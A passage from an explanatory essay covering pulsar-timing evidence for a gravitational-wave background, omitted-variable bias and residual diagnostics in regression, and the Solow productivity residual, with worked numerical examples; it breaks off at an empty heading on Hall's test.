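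An error in the reference clock on Earth shifts every pulsar's pulses by the same amount, while the shift from an error in the solar-system model depends on the pulsar's direction. For example, if astronomers have Jupiter's orbit slightly wrong, they misplace the solar system's centre of mass. Pulses from one side of the sky then seem early, pulses from the opposite side seem late, and pulses arriving at right angles to the error are unaffected. In this dipole pattern, the correlation between two pulsars' residuals follows the cosine of the angle between the pulsars.

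A gravitational wave affects each pulse at both ends of its journey. The effects at the pulsars' end are unrelated, because the pulsars are so far apart, but all the pulsars share the effect at the Earth. A wave stretches space in one direction while squeezing it at right angles, so pulsars in the same or opposite directions tend to agree and pulsars about 90° apart tend to disagree. In 1983 Ronald Hellings and George Downs averaged this effect over waves arriving equally from all directions. For two pulsars separated by an angle *ξ*, the correlation is

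Γ(*ξ*) = (3/2)*x* ln *x* − *x*/4 + 1/2, where *x* = (1 − cos *ξ*)/2.

At 90°, for example, *x* is 1/2 and the terms are −0.520, −0.125 and +0.5, which add up to −0.145. The curve starts at 0.5 instead of 1 because half of each pulsar's gravitational-wave signal comes from waves passing the pulsar itself, and that half is not correlated with the signals from other pulsars.

| Source of the residuals | 0° apart | 90° apart | 180° apart |
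|---|---|---|---|
| Separate noise in each pulsar | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clock error | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Solar-system error | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Gravitational waves | 0.5 | −0.145 | 0.25 |

The patterns are harder to separate than the table suggests when the number of pulsars is limited and they are unevenly spread. Mingarelli and colleagues describe an example from the 11-year data set of NANOGrav, a North American collaboration. The evidence for a signal shared by the pulsars depended on which solar-system model the analysts used, and it vanished once they allowed for errors in the planets' orbits. Tracking of the Juno spacecraft has since improved estimates of Jupiter's orbit so much that Agazie and colleagues consider this error negligible.

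### The evidence announced in 2023

By 2020 NANOGrav had found slow fluctuations of similar size in many of its pulsars. This was not yet evidence of gravitational waves, because the pulsars could have similar spin noise. According to *The Dawn of Gravitational Wave Astronomy at Light-year Wavelengths* (2025), NANOGrav first recovered the Hellings–Downs curve from preliminary data in the spring of 2020. It announced the result on 29 June 2023, the same day as groups in Europe and India, in Australia, and in China.

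Agazie and colleagues used 16 years of observations of 67 pulsars, which make 2,211 pairs. They found that the data were 200 to 1,000 times more probable (a ratio called the Bayes factor) under a model in which the fluctuations follow the Hellings–Downs curve than under one with equally large but unrelated fluctuations. The ratio depended on how many frequencies they included.

To judge whether chance could produce such a large Bayes factor, they needed data without correlations between pulsars, but they couldn't observe pulsars without gravitational waves. So they split the shared fluctuations into waves of different periods and shifted each pulsar's waves in time by random amounts. This keeps the fluctuations the same size but removes any agreement between pulsars, much as shuffling a candle's readings removes a trend. Five of 5,000 altered data sets gave a larger Bayes factor than the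 real data. For a simpler statistic, a weighted sum of the correlations, 19 of 400,000 gave a larger value.

The second figure was probably too favourable. Yu and Allen (2025), in *Stochastic gravitational-wave background search using data from five pulsar timing arrays*, point out that sliding a wave leaves its strength unchanged, whereas random variation would change the strength too, so the altered data sets vary too little. Agazie and colleagues had also tried 27,000 fully simulated data sets, which gave a probability of a chance result more than three times as high. A later calculation put NANOGrav's result at 3.16σ, meaning that a result at least this strong would arise by chance about once in 1,300 tries. By convention, a detection requires 5σ, or a probability of less than one in three million.

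Some other checks did not rely on this method. The pulsars observed at Arecibo and those observed at Green Bank each showed signs of the curve when analysed separately. The team also predicted each pulsar's residuals from those of all the others, and the predictions were better overall when the team assumed Hellings–Downs correlations. The same assumption made the predictions worse in 39 of 40 simulations without correlations.

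The data showed a hint of a wave with a period of about eight years that was the same in every pulsar, as a clock error would produce. The team audited the clocks at both telescopes and found nothing wrong, and the pattern remains unexplained. It may be chance, because a pure Hellings–Downs signal would create an equally strong false hint about 11% of the time.

The pattern does not yet identify the type of wave either. Some alternatives to Einstein's theory allow an extra kind of gravitational wave with a different correlation curve. NANOGrav's search for it, *The NANOGrav 15-year data set* (2023), found a Bayes factor of only about 2 in favour of the Hellings–Downs curve. The evidence that the pulsars are correlated is therefore much stronger than the evidence for that exact curve.

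### More pulsars and better noise models

Yu and Allen summarise how confident each array was in its own data:

| Array | Pulsars | Years | Stated result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parkes (Australia) | 30 | 18 | "no support for or against" |
| European and Indian | 25 | 25 | "marginal evidence", or "evidence" from the last 10 years alone |
| Chinese | 57 | 3 | "some evidence" |
| NANOGrav | 67 | 16 | "compelling evidence" |
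| MeerKAT (South Africa) | 83 | 4.5 | "high significance" or "no significance", depending on the noise model |

Yu and Allen then merged all the public data, which excludes the Chinese array, into one set of 121 pulsars, which form 7,260 pairs. The Bayes factor rose to about 26,000. The average significance was between 3.3σ and 4.3σ, depending on the statistic, which is the strongest evidence so far but still below 5σ. They deliberately ran a standard analysis without refining it as they went, because repeated refinement can mislead people looking for weak signals.

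*The Indian Pulsar Timing Array Data Release 2* (2026) gives only an upper limit on the background, based on 27 pulsars observed for at most 7.2 years. The limit is well above the strength that longer-running arrays report, so it does not contradict their results.

The MeerKAT result shows how much depends on the noise model. Much of the noise comes from thin gas between the stars, which delays low radio frequencies more than high ones. Gravitational waves delay all frequencies equally, so comparing residuals across frequencies separates the two causes, much as comparing them across pulsars does. In *The NANOGrav 15 yr Data Set*, Agarwal, Agazie and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the NANOGrav data with a gas model tailored to each pulsar. The Bayes factor rose about eightfold, to 1,571, but the significance rose only from 3.16σ to 3.32σ.

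Yu and Allen worried about refinements like tailoring models to the data. Here the analysts chose each pulsar's model using only that pulsar's data, so their choices seem unlikely to have created agreement between pulsars.

The earlier analysis had found surprisingly strong correlated fluctuations with a period of about two years, which might have come from a single pair of black holes. The better noise models also removed most of this excess. Agarwal and colleagues think it came from brief disturbances in one pulsar, PSR J1713+0747. A correlation averaged over thousands of pulsar pairs can still depend heavily on one precisely timed pulsar.

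### What fitting the spin removes

The timing fit also removes some of the signal the arrays are built to detect. Adjusting a pulsar's spin and slowdown amounts to subtracting the best-fitting parabola from its residuals. The effect of a gravitational wave with a period much longer than the observations also looks like a parabola, so the fit removes it as if it were part of the pulsar's slowdown.

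Suppose the observations are evenly spaced, equally precise and cover 16 years. Fitting a parabola then removes an average of 10% of the mean square of a wave with an 8-year period, 77% for a 16-year period and more than 99% for a 32-year period, where the average is over the wave's possible starting points. Unfortunately, the slow waves are also the strongest. If the background comes from pairs of black holes, halving the frequency should make the power in the residuals about 20 times greater.

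Fitting the pulsar's position has a similar effect at a period of one year, because a gravitational wave with that period looks like a position error. In the analysis by Agarwal and colleagues, the data barely constrain the background at that period.

Astronomers cannot skip the fit, because nobody has a separate measurement of how fast each pulsar would slow down without the waves. Wright, Wayt and colleagues (2025), in *FrankenStat I*, describe the usual compromise of considering every possible adjustment of the timing model when estimating the background. This keeps a poor fit from creating a false signal, but it cannot recover what the parabola absorbed. Longer observations help, because 32 years of a 32-year wave look much less like a parabola than 16 years of it do. Mingarelli and colleagues also describe searches for very slow waves in the fitted timing quantities, where the absorbed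 signal ends up.

### What produces the background?

The leading candidate is a large population of black-hole pairs. When two galaxies merge, the giant black holes at their centres can orbit each other and emit gravitational waves with periods of years to decades. If the pairs lose energy only through these waves, the power in the residuals should fall with frequency as *f* to the power −4.33. NANOGrav's 2023 estimate of the exponent was −3.2, with −4.33 at the edge of the 99% range. The better noise models moved the estimate to −3.5, and Yu and Allen found about −3.8. The pull of nearby stars and gas on the pairs could explain a shallower slope, but so could remaining errors in the noise models.

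These slopes are less secure than the evidence for correlations. Yu and Allen note that, with fewer than about 1,500 pulsars, most of the information about the background's strength and slope comes from each pulsar's own fluctuations, not from correlations between pulsars. Noise in individual pulsars can therefore bias the slope even if the Hellings–Downs pattern is real.

The Hellings–Downs curve cannot identify the source, because any waves that arrive evenly from all directions produce the same curve. Other proposed sources include cosmic strings (hypothetical thin defects in space), abrupt changes of state in the early universe, and the rapid expansion called inflation. In *Pulsar Timing Arrays Could Look for Evidence of Dark Matter Stars*, Koberlein (2026) reports another proposal, supermassive "dark stars" in the early universe. Wright and colleagues think current data are not enough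 to distinguish between black holes and these more exotic origins.

If pairs of black holes produce the background, it should become more uneven across the sky at higher frequencies, where fewer pairs contribute, and a nearby pair might stand out. In one population that Mingarelli and colleagues use as an illustration, about a million pairs contribute at 2 nanohertz (a 16-year period) but only about a thousand at 20 nanohertz. NANOGrav has checked 114 galaxies that may contain such pairs and followed up two closely, but both were consistent with noise. Finding a pair whose gravitational waves matched an orbit already known from ordinary telescopes would be a good independent check that such pairs emit at these frequencies. Astronomers would still have to show that there are enough pairs to produce the whole background.

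## Regression with an omitted variable: what residuals show and what they hide

Omitted-variable bias is a common problem in regression, the standard way of fitting models in economics, medicine and the social sciences. The fit absorbs part of the omitted variable's effect, much as fitting a pulsar's spin absorbs part of a gravitational wave's signal, and only the rest appears in the residuals.

### Why residuals never correlate with an included variable

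A regression predicts an outcome *y* by multiplying each included variable by a coefficient, also called a slope, and adding the results to a constant. For example, it might predict pay from schooling and age. The least-squares method sets the constant and coefficients to the values that minimize the sum of the squared residuals.

This choice forces the residuals to be uncorrelated with every included variable. Let *e* be the residuals from the best fit, and let *c* be the sum of *x* times *e* over all the cases. Now change the slope on *x* by a small amount *t*. Each residual becomes *e* − *tx*, and the sum of squares becomes

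Σ*e*² − 2*tc* + *t*²Σ*x*².

If *c* were not zero, a small enough *t* with the same sign as *c* would make this less than Σ*e*². But Σ*e*² is the smallest possible sum, so *c* must be zero. The same argument applied to the constant shows that the residuals average zero, and together these results make the correlation zero.

The proof does not assume that the model is right. Students learn to check that the residuals average about zero, but any regression with a constant passes this check. Candle B's residuals could rise steadily only because nobody had fitted the burning rate to its readings. Fitting a least-squares line to them gives a rate of 18.7 mm an hour and a starting height of 195.6 mm, and every residual is then smaller than half a millimetre. If a draught caused the original pattern, its effect is now included in the fitted rate and starting height, and the residuals no longer show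 it.

### An omitted variable that leaves a clean plot

Suppose that pay (*y*) depends equally on schooling (*x*) and family background (*z*):

*y* = *x* + *z* + noise.

All three terms have mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise is unrelated to the other two. Children from better-off families tend to stay in school longer, so *z* = 0.8*x* + *u*, where *u* is the part of family background that schooling does not predict. The variance of *u* is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

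An analyst who has no data on family background regresses *y* on *x* alone. Substituting for *z* gives

*y* = 1.8*x* + (*u* + noise).

The estimated slope is therefore 1.8 instead of 1. Only 36% of the variance of *z* remains in the residual, and that part is unrelated to *x*, so a plot of the residuals against *x* shows no pattern. The regression also explains 70% of the variance in pay, which many analysts would consider a success.

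A slope of 1.8 is right for guessing a person's pay from their schooling, because schooling is also a clue to family background, but it is wrong for predicting how pay would change if a government gave people more schooling and left their families as they were.

The slope can even have the wrong sign. If *z* had a coefficient of −2, the slope on *x* would be 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, and the plot would look just as clean. Peng Ding's textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) treats such reversals as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship changes direction once the analyst accounts for another variable.

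### The general formula, and the right way to add a variable

Suppose the analyst later obtains data on family background and regresses the residuals from the first regression on *z*. The slope is only 0.36, because the first regression's coefficient on *x* already includes the part of *z*'s effect that *x* and *z* share.

The correct method is to remove *x* from *z* first. Regressing *z* on *x* leaves *u*, and regressing the pay residuals on *u* gives a slope of 0.36/0.36 = 1, the true value. To see why this works in general, write the full regression as *y* = *bx* + *cz* + *e* and split *z* into *dx* + *u*. Then

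*y* = (*b* + *cd*)*x* + *cu* + *e*.

No two of *x*, *u* and *e* are correlated, so a regression of *y* on *u* alone gives exactly *c*. This is the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem. It is named after economists who published it in 1933 and 1963, though *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020) traces it to the statistician Udny Yule in 1907. Ding notes in the textbook that the analyst must remove *x* from *z* but need not remove it from *y*. Ding also warns that the theorem is pure algebra. The regression does not hold *x* constant, as only an experiment could, even though people often describe *c* as the effect of *z* "holding *x* constant".

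The same line gives the omitted-variable bias formula. A regression of *y* on *x* alone gives *x* a coefficient of *b* + *cd*, so the bias is *cd*, the omitted variable's coefficient times its slope on *x*. With several included variables, *d* is the coefficient on *x* in a regression of *z* on all of them.

The bias and the trace in the residual move in opposite directions. In the pay example, with *c* fixed at 1 and only the correlation between *x* and *z* changing:

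| Correlation of *z* with *x* | Bias in the slope on *x* | Share of *z*'s variance in the residual |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 36% |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 2% |

An omitted variable is therefore easiest to find in the residuals when it doesn't bias the slope. The residual contains only the part of *z* that the included variables don't predict. This matters when people use a residual to measure the missing cause, as economists do with productivity.

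An analyst working from residuals can correct the first attempt by repeating both fits. Subtracting 0.36*z* from pay and refitting the slope on *x* gives 1.51 instead of 1.8. Subtracting 1.51*x* from pay and refitting the slope on *z* then gives 0.59, and the next round raises it to 0.74. The two slopes gradually approach 1. Le Verrier avoided this problem by solving for the orbits of Uranus and the unknown planet together.

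### What the standard tests detect

Each of the main diagnostic tests checks for one kind of pattern, so whether it detects an omitted variable depends on the pattern that variable leaves in the residuals.

The Durbin–Watson test, published in 1950–51, checks whether residuals are correlated over time. Its statistic is the sum of the squared differences between successive residuals, divided by the sum of the squared residuals. It is about 2 when the residuals are unrelated and near 0 when they change slowly. For the original candle residuals, it is 2.4 for candle A and 0.29 for candle B. If the pay data were yearly figures for one country, the test could detect a *u* that persisted from year to year, but not one that varied independently. Because the test compares only neighbouring residuals, it can miss a pattern that repeats every four quarters. Durbin showed in 1970 that it is also unreliable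 when the model uses last year's *y* to predict this year's.

Ramsey's RESET, published in 1969, tests for curvature by adding the square, cube and fourth power of the model's predictions to the regression and checking whether they improve the fit. It would detect the omission of family background if average family background rose along a curve as schooling increased, but in the example the relationship is a straight line, so RESET would miss it. The statistics package Stata calls its RESET command "ovtest", for omitted variables, which overstates what the test can detect.

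White's test checks for changes in the residuals' spread by regressing the squared residuals on the included variables, their squares and their products. The Breusch–Pagan test is similar but usually leaves out the squares and products. Such tests can detect an omitted variable that changes the effect of an included one. For example, if schooling raises some people's pay more than others' for reasons nobody recorded, the residuals will be more spread out among people whose schooling is far from average.

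When the analyst suspects a particular omitted variable *z* and has data on it, an added-variable plot is better than any of these. It plots the residuals of *y* against the residuals of *z*, both taken from regressions on the included variables. In the pay example, the points scatter around a line with a slope of 1. The plot also shows whether the slope depends on one or two unusual cases.

When a model fails a residual test, the test does not reliably identify the fault. In *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (2023), Li, Cook and colleagues ran three tests on residuals with an S-shaped curve. RESET rejected the model, and so did the Breusch–Pagan test and a test for non-normal residuals, although the only fault was the missing curve.

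Passing every residual test doesn't show that the model includes every variable that matters. If schooling (*x*), family background (*z*) and the noise all follow bell curves, the data on schooling and pay (*y*) have exactly the same distribution as they would if family background had no effect, the true slope were 1.8 and the noise had a variance of 1.36. No test or plot that uses only *x* and *y* can distinguish the two cases, however many people the analyst surveys. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) makes the general point that data alone cannot refute the assumption of zero omitted-variable bias.

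### Correlated residuals: correct the errors or change the model?

Econometricians have long disagreed about what to do when a test finds a pattern, such as residuals that stay positive for years and then stay negative.

One response is to keep the model and correct its standard errors, which measure how much the estimated slope would vary from sample to sample. The usual formula assumes that errors are uncorrelated across observations, so it understates this variation when both *x* and the residuals change slowly. Robust formulas allow for the correlation but do not change the estimated slope.

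An older response, the Cochrane–Orcutt method, also changes the slope estimate. It assumes that each error is a fraction *ρ* of the previous one plus a new shock. The method estimates *ρ* from the residuals, then regresses *y*ₜ − *ρy*ₜ₋₁ on *x*ₜ − *ρx*ₜ₋₁. If the assumption is right, the new residuals are uncorrelated and the slope estimate is more precise.

Hendry and Mizon (1978), in *Serial Correlation as a Convenient Simplification, not a Nuisance*, objected to using this method as an automatic repair. Multiplied out, the Cochrane–Orcutt model is

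*y*ₜ = *ρy*ₜ₋₁ + *bx*ₜ − *ρbx*ₜ₋₁ + shock.

This is a special case of a regression on last period's *y*, this period's *x* and last period's *x*, in which the coefficient on last period's *x* must equal minus the product of the other two. The analyst can fit the general regression and test this restriction, called the common factor restriction. If it fails, the correlation is a sign that the model is wrong. Otherwise, the analyst can model the errors as correlated and estimate one fewer coefficient.

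Mizon (1995), in *A simple message for autocorrelation correctors*, whose title ends with the word "don't", went further. He showed that the method can give the wrong slope even in an infinitely large sample whose errors really do follow the assumed pattern. It is easy to construct such a case. Let

*y*ₜ = 0.5*y*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ + shock,

where *x* and the shock are new independent draws each period with equal variance. A one-unit rise in *x* raises *y* by 1 at once, and by 2 in the end if the rise is permanent. Regressing *y* on *x* alone gives a slope of 1, and each error is half the previous one plus something new, just as Cochrane–Orcutt assumes. But applying the correction with *ρ* = 0.5 changes the slope to 0.8, which is neither the immediate effect nor the eventual one. The part of each error that is "new" includes last period's *x*, and the corrected regression contains last period's *x*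 as well.

The general regression correctly gives coefficients of 0.5, 1 and 0 in this case. The restriction would require the last to be −0.5, so a test would reject the restriction. Mizon recommended starting with such a general model and simplifying it only where the data allow. In *Improving the Teaching of Econometrics* (2016), he and David Hendry were still calling for a major change in how universities teach the subject.

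Some of the best evidence for their side comes from time series that wander. Clive Granger and Paul Newbold simulated pairs of unrelated random walks, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. They found a significant relationship in 76% of their regressions, according to Reed College's *Regression with Stationary Time Series*. The same chapter regresses attendance at American League baseball games on GDP. GDP explains 94% of the variance in attendance, but yearly changes in GDP explain only 0.5% of the variance in yearly changes in attendance. The residuals in such regressions are usually strongly correlated over time, which gives an analyst reason to doubt the relationship itself.

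Correlated residuals do not always mean that the slope is wrong. In the constructed case, the plain regression correctly estimated the immediate effect, and an analyst who wanted only that number needed only a better standard error. Sometimes the correlation comes from how people arranged the data. For example, if an investor calculates the return over the past twelve months every month, neighbouring figures share eleven months, so their errors are correlated even if the model is perfect. Fertile patches of soil also leave a pattern in the residuals, but they do not bias the estimated effect of fertiliser if the farmer assigned it to plots at random.

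This reply seems right, but it depends on knowing why the residuals are correlated. In the pay example, correcting the standard error would give a more accurate measure of the uncertainty around 1.8, but it would not move the estimate closer to 1.

The same choice arises when the spread of the residuals changes, and *Linear Model and Extensions* gives two examples. In the first, which uses international aid data that the political scientists Gary King and Margaret Roberts had used, the *t*-statistic (the slope divided by its standard error) for the logarithm of population is −8.3 with ordinary standard errors but −4.5 with robust ones. Taking the logarithm of aid changes these figures to −2.9 and −2.6, so the gap came mostly from a straight-line model that fitted badly. In the second, on Boston house prices, the *t*-statistic for the number of rooms falls from 9.1 to 4.6 with robust standard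 errors. With logarithms it still falls from 5.4 to 3.3, so the uneven spread seems to be real and the correction is appropriate. A large gap between the two kinds of standard error is therefore a good reason to re-examine the model before relying on either.

### Lineups: can people pick out the real plot?

In 2009, Andreas Buja and colleagues proposed a test, modelled on a police lineup, to guard against reading too much into chance patterns. The analyst hides the real plot among 19 "null" plots, which show the residuals to expect if the model were right, and asks someone who has not seen the data to pick the odd one out. If the model is right, the viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real plot.

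To make a null plot, the analyst draws random numbers from a bell curve, regresses them on the same included variables and rescales the residuals to match the real ones. Any features of the real plot that come from the included variables therefore appear in the null plots too.

Li and colleagues used lineups to compare people with conventional tests. They recruited 443 people online, who made 7,974 evaluations of 1,152 lineups. The real plots came from simulated data with one of two faults, a missing curve or a changing spread, at various strengths and sample sizes. For the main comparison they used lineups in which the predictor was spread evenly, each judged by 11 people:

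| Fault in the model | Rejected by the conventional test | Rejected by people |
|---|---|---|
| Missing curve | 69% (RESET) | 32% |
| Changing spread | 76% (Breusch–Pagan) | 56% |

People rejected only one model that the tests had accepted. Li and colleagues conclude that the tests are too sensitive, because they often reject a model over a departure too small to see. But every model in this comparison was wrong, so none of the tests' extra rejections was a false alarm. Whether they were useful depends on how much the small faults would harm later conclusions, which the experiment did not measure. Li and colleagues say that someone still needs to work out how large a departure is too large.

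Looking at the residuals had one clear advantage in these results, which is that viewers did not need to know which shape to look for. RESET did poorly on a complicated curve with many turns, because powers up to the fourth cannot follow it well. Adding powers up to the sixth helped, but an analyst would not normally know that in advance.

Long and Kay (2024), in *Old Wine in a New Bottle?*, criticise how researchers analyse lineups. They reanalysed an experiment on colour maps in which half of the lineups contained no odd plot. Two participants could be about equally good at telling the plots apart, yet one was much readier to report a difference. A simple success rate mixes this readiness with ability. The criticism casts more doubt on comparisons between people and tests than on the 1 in 20 figure, because a viewer who must choose one of 20 equivalent plots has the same chance of picking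 the real one however eager they are to see a pattern.

Lineups take a lot of human effort, so Li, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Assessment of Residual Plots with Computer Vision Models*, trained an image-recognition network to replace the viewers. They used 80,000 residual plots simulated from models with known faults, and the network learned to estimate how far each plot was from one a correct model would produce. They then gave it lineups from the earlier experiment and rejected a model if its real plot scored highest of the 20. The network agreed with the conventional tests in 80% of the curvature lineups and 86% of the spread lineups, but with people in only 67% and 68%. It was more sensitive than people but less sensitive than the tests.

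Two of their examples show what the comparison with null plots adds. In the first, the model is correct, but the residuals form a triangle and the Breusch–Pagan test rejects the model (*p* = 0.046). The triangle also appears in the null plots, because the included variable has a skewed distribution, and the network accepts the model. In the second, the residuals form the outline of a dinosaur. The network rejects the model, but RESET and the Breusch–Pagan test do not (*p* > 0.3 for both). A test for non-normality also detects the problem, though analysts do not always run one. The group has since released the network as free software. *Automated residual plot assessment with the R package autovi* (Li, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes the software, which by default compares the real plot with 100 null plots.

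Neither people nor the network would detect that family background is missing in the pay example, because the null plots would look just like the real one. A viewer would pick the real plot about one time in 20.

### Sensitivity analysis: how strong would a missing variable have to be?

When residuals cannot reveal a missing variable, an analyst can still calculate how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. In 2020 Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett rewrote the bias formula for this purpose, in terms of two shares:

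- *A* is the share of the variance in *x*, after removing the other included variables, that the missing variable explains.
- *B* is the share of the residual variance in *y* that it explains.

The size of the bias is then

√(*B* × *A*/(1 − *A*)) × (standard deviation of *y*'s residuals)/(standard deviation of *x* after removing the other included variables).

In the pay example, *A* is 0.64 and *B* is 0.36/1.36, or about 0.26. The ratio of standard deviations is √1.36, or about 1.17, and the formula gives the correct value, 0.8.

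The analyst cannot learn *A* or *B* from the data. *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron-Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding* (2022) proves that any pair of values from 0 up to, but not including, 1 is compatible with the observed data. But the analyst can calculate which values would reduce the slope to zero. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) describes two summaries that Cinelli and Hazlett recommend reporting. The robustness value is the share of both *x* and *y* that the missing variable would have to explain to reduce the slope to zero, if the two shares were equal. For the slope of 1.8, it is 76%. In the extreme scenario, the missing variable explains all of the residual variance in *y*, and it would then have to explain 70% of *x* to do the same.

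Family background explains less than this, so it could not have produced the whole slope of 1.8, but it did produce 0.8 of it. A high robustness value for the claim that an effect exists gives much less assurance about the effect's size, so an analyst who cares about the size should repeat the calculation for a smaller change in the slope.

A medical result in *Sensitivity analysis via the proportion of unmeasured confounding* (2019) is much more fragile. After adjustment for the recorded variables, patients who had a catheter placed in the right side of the heart were 4.2 percentage points less likely to survive for 30 days. The robustness value happens to be 4.2% too, and a missing variable that explained 1.7% of both treatment and survival could make the result statistically insignificant. A missing variable of that strength is easy to imagine, because doctors choose whom to treat partly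 by how ill the patients look.

To judge whether a strength is plausible, analysts often compare the missing variable with a recorded one. In the catheter study, the result would lose significance if the missing variable were about twice as strong as a "do not resuscitate" order on the first day. Such comparisons make the numbers easier to picture, but they assume that the recorded variables are a fair guide to the missing ones. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) notes that there is no general reason to believe this, and *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) lists the use of such comparisons among the field's open problems. Investigators usually record the variables they already know to be important, so the missing ones might be weaker. But they also leave out things that are hard to measure, and some of those matter a great deal.

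How strong missing variables must be to overturn a conclusion can also depend heavily on what the analyst assumes about their effect on the outcome. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias when the Controls are Endogenous* (2022) calculates how strongly missing variables could influence the supposed cause, relative to the recorded ones, before a conclusion fails. For a survey question about cutting spending on the poor, the limit is about 3% of the recorded variables' influence if the missing variables could affect responses by any amount, and 54% if the analyst also limits that effect.

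Sensitivity analysis therefore replaces a question about the residuals with one about the subject, which somebody with outside knowledge may be able to answer. Where possible, it is better to break the link between *x* and the missing variable. If an experimenter could assign schooling at random, family background would no longer vary with it, and the regression would give the correct slope of 1. The residuals would nevertheless be larger, because they would contain all of *z*. Their variance would rise from 1.36 to 2, and the share of variance explained would fall from 70% to 33%.

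## The Solow residual in economic growth

Economists usually estimate technical progress by taking the growth of a country's output and subtracting the growth they attribute to extra capital and labour. They call the remainder the Solow residual, or total factor productivity. Robert Solow, who set out the method in 1957, called it "technical change". But it also includes the effects of any other cause of growth that the calculation leaves out, and of any mistake in measuring the inputs.

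### Deriving the residual

Suppose output depends on capital, hours of labour and the techniques people use. Write *y*, *k* and *l* for the growth rates of output, capital and labour. Over a short period,

*y* = *a* + (capital's weight × *k*) + (labour's weight × *l*),

where *a* is the growth due to better techniques. Labour's weight is the percentage by which output rises when hours rise by 1% and nothing else changes, and capital's weight is the equivalent for capital.

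Nobody observes these weights directly, so Solow inferred them from prices. A firm in a competitive market hires labour until one more hour adds only as much to the value of output as it costs in wages. Raising hours by 1% therefore adds 1% of the wage bill, and as a share of output this is 1% times labour's share of income. The same reasoning gives capital a weight equal to its own income share. If doubling both inputs exactly doubles output, which economists call constant returns to scale, the two weights add up to 1. With *s* as capital's share,

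*a* = *y* − *sk* − (1 − *s*)*l*.

Suppose output grows by 3%, capital by 3% and labour by 1%, and capital's share is 0.3. Capital accounts for 0.9 points of growth and labour for 0.7, which leaves a residual of 1.4 points.

An economist could instead estimate the weights by regressing output growth on capital and labour growth. But firms tend to invest and hire more when techniques improve, so the estimates would have omitted-variable bias. Solow's method avoids this, but it assumes competitive markets and constant returns, and it requires accurate measures of the inputs. If capital's true weight in the example were 0.4, the residual would be 1.2% instead of 1.4%, and the calculation would not reveal the mistake.

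### A measure of ignorance

Solow applied the method to the private non-farm economy of the United States from 1909 to 1949. Output per hour roughly doubled in that time. Extra capital per hour accounted for about an eighth of the increase, and the residual for the other seven-eighths. He warned that he was using "technical change" as shorthand for any shift in the relationship between inputs and output, including the effects of a better-educated workforce.

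A year earlier, Abramovitz (1956), in *Resource and Output Trends in the United States Since 1870*, had reached a similar result over a longer period. Between the decades 1869–78 and 1944–53, output per person roughly quadrupled. Capital per person tripled, but hours worked per person fell by 6%. Combining capital and labour with weights from the 1920s, he found that inputs per person had risen by only 14%, so output per unit of input must have risen by about 250%. With weights from the 1870s, when capital was more expensive relative to labour, inputs per person rose by 44% and output per unit of input by 175%, so most of the growth was still unexplained.

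Abramovitz called this result "some sort of measure of our ignorance" about the causes of growth. He also suggested what might explain some of the unexplained growth. Employment had shifted away from teenagers and old men towards people of more productive ages. Spending on health, education and research raised later output, but the statistics did not count it as investment. Although inputs per person had barely grown, total hours had tripled and total capital had grown more than ninefold, so any advantage of producing on a larger scale would appear as productivity. He still expected a large unexplained remainder after these corrections.

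### Jorgenson and Griliches measure the inputs again

Jorgenson and Griliches (1967), in *The Explanation of Productivity Change*, proposed that the residual was mostly measurement error and that productivity growth would be negligible if economists measured output and inputs accurately. They objected that relabelling the residual "Technical Progress" or "Advance of Knowledge" did not explain it.

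Some of their corrections adjusted for the quality of inputs. An engineer's hour of work usually adds more to output than a labourer's, so they weighted hours by pay. A machine that wears out in five years must earn more each year, per dollar of its price, than a building that lasts fifty, so they weighted each type of capital by its estimated rental cost.

Other corrections concerned prices. Statisticians estimate the quantity of new capital by dividing what firms spend on it by a price index. If the index rises too fast, the estimate of capital grows too slowly and the residual is too large. The official index for buildings rose too fast because it tracked the cost of materials and wages and missed improvements in how builders worked.

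The last major correction accounted for machines running more hours a year. After all the corrections, the residual contributed only 0.10 percentage points to the average annual output growth of 3.59% between 1945 and 1965.

### Denison's reply

Edward Denison replied in 1969 in *Some Major Issues in Productivity Analysis*. He had estimated the residual at 1.37 points for 1950–62, and he compared the two calculations step by step to find out why they differed. The choice of years explained 0.20 points of the 1.27-point gap. Jorgenson and Griliches had started in 1945, when wartime production distorted the figures, and starting in 1948 would have raised their residual from 0.10 to 0.74. Both sides thought education had raised the quality of labour by 0.75% a year.

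The largest difference, 0.58 points, came from the hours that capital was in use. Jorgenson and Griliches relied on a study of electric motors in factories, which compared the power the motors consumed with what they would have consumed running all year. The study implied that hours of use were rising by about 1.6% a year. They applied this rate to all capital and land, which had a weight of 36%, and 36% of 1.6 is 0.58.

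Denison pointed out that factory machinery driven by electric motors made up at most 1.4% of total input, so the same figures justified a correction of about 0.03 points. Any larger correction depended on assuming that the use of houses, office buildings and farmland had increased at the same rate. He asked of farmland, "have the seasons changed?" The growth rate was probably too high, since part of it came from comparing the depression year 1939 with 1954.

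He also argued that running machines for longer does not necessarily increase capital input. Suppose one industry runs its machines for 120 hours a week and another for 40. Each has $1 million of machinery earning 10% a year. If $500,000 of machinery moves from the second industry to the first, total machine-hours rise by 25%. But the machinery still earns a total of $200,000 a year, so its contribution to output has not changed. A correction based on average hours would wrongly record an increase in capital input.

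Denison's criticism of the size of this correction is convincing, but his own comparison was incomplete because it ended with 0.33 points of "other differences". According to a footnote, he obtained that figure as a residual.

By 1972 Jorgenson and Griliches had revised their study and attributed much more growth to productivity, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *100 Years, the Centennial of the Survey of Current Business* (2021), but the two sides still disagreed about how to measure capital. Much of Jorgenson and Griliches' approach has nevertheless become standard. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the official productivity figures, adjusts hours for workers' education and experience and weights types of capital by estimated rental prices.

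### Hall's test

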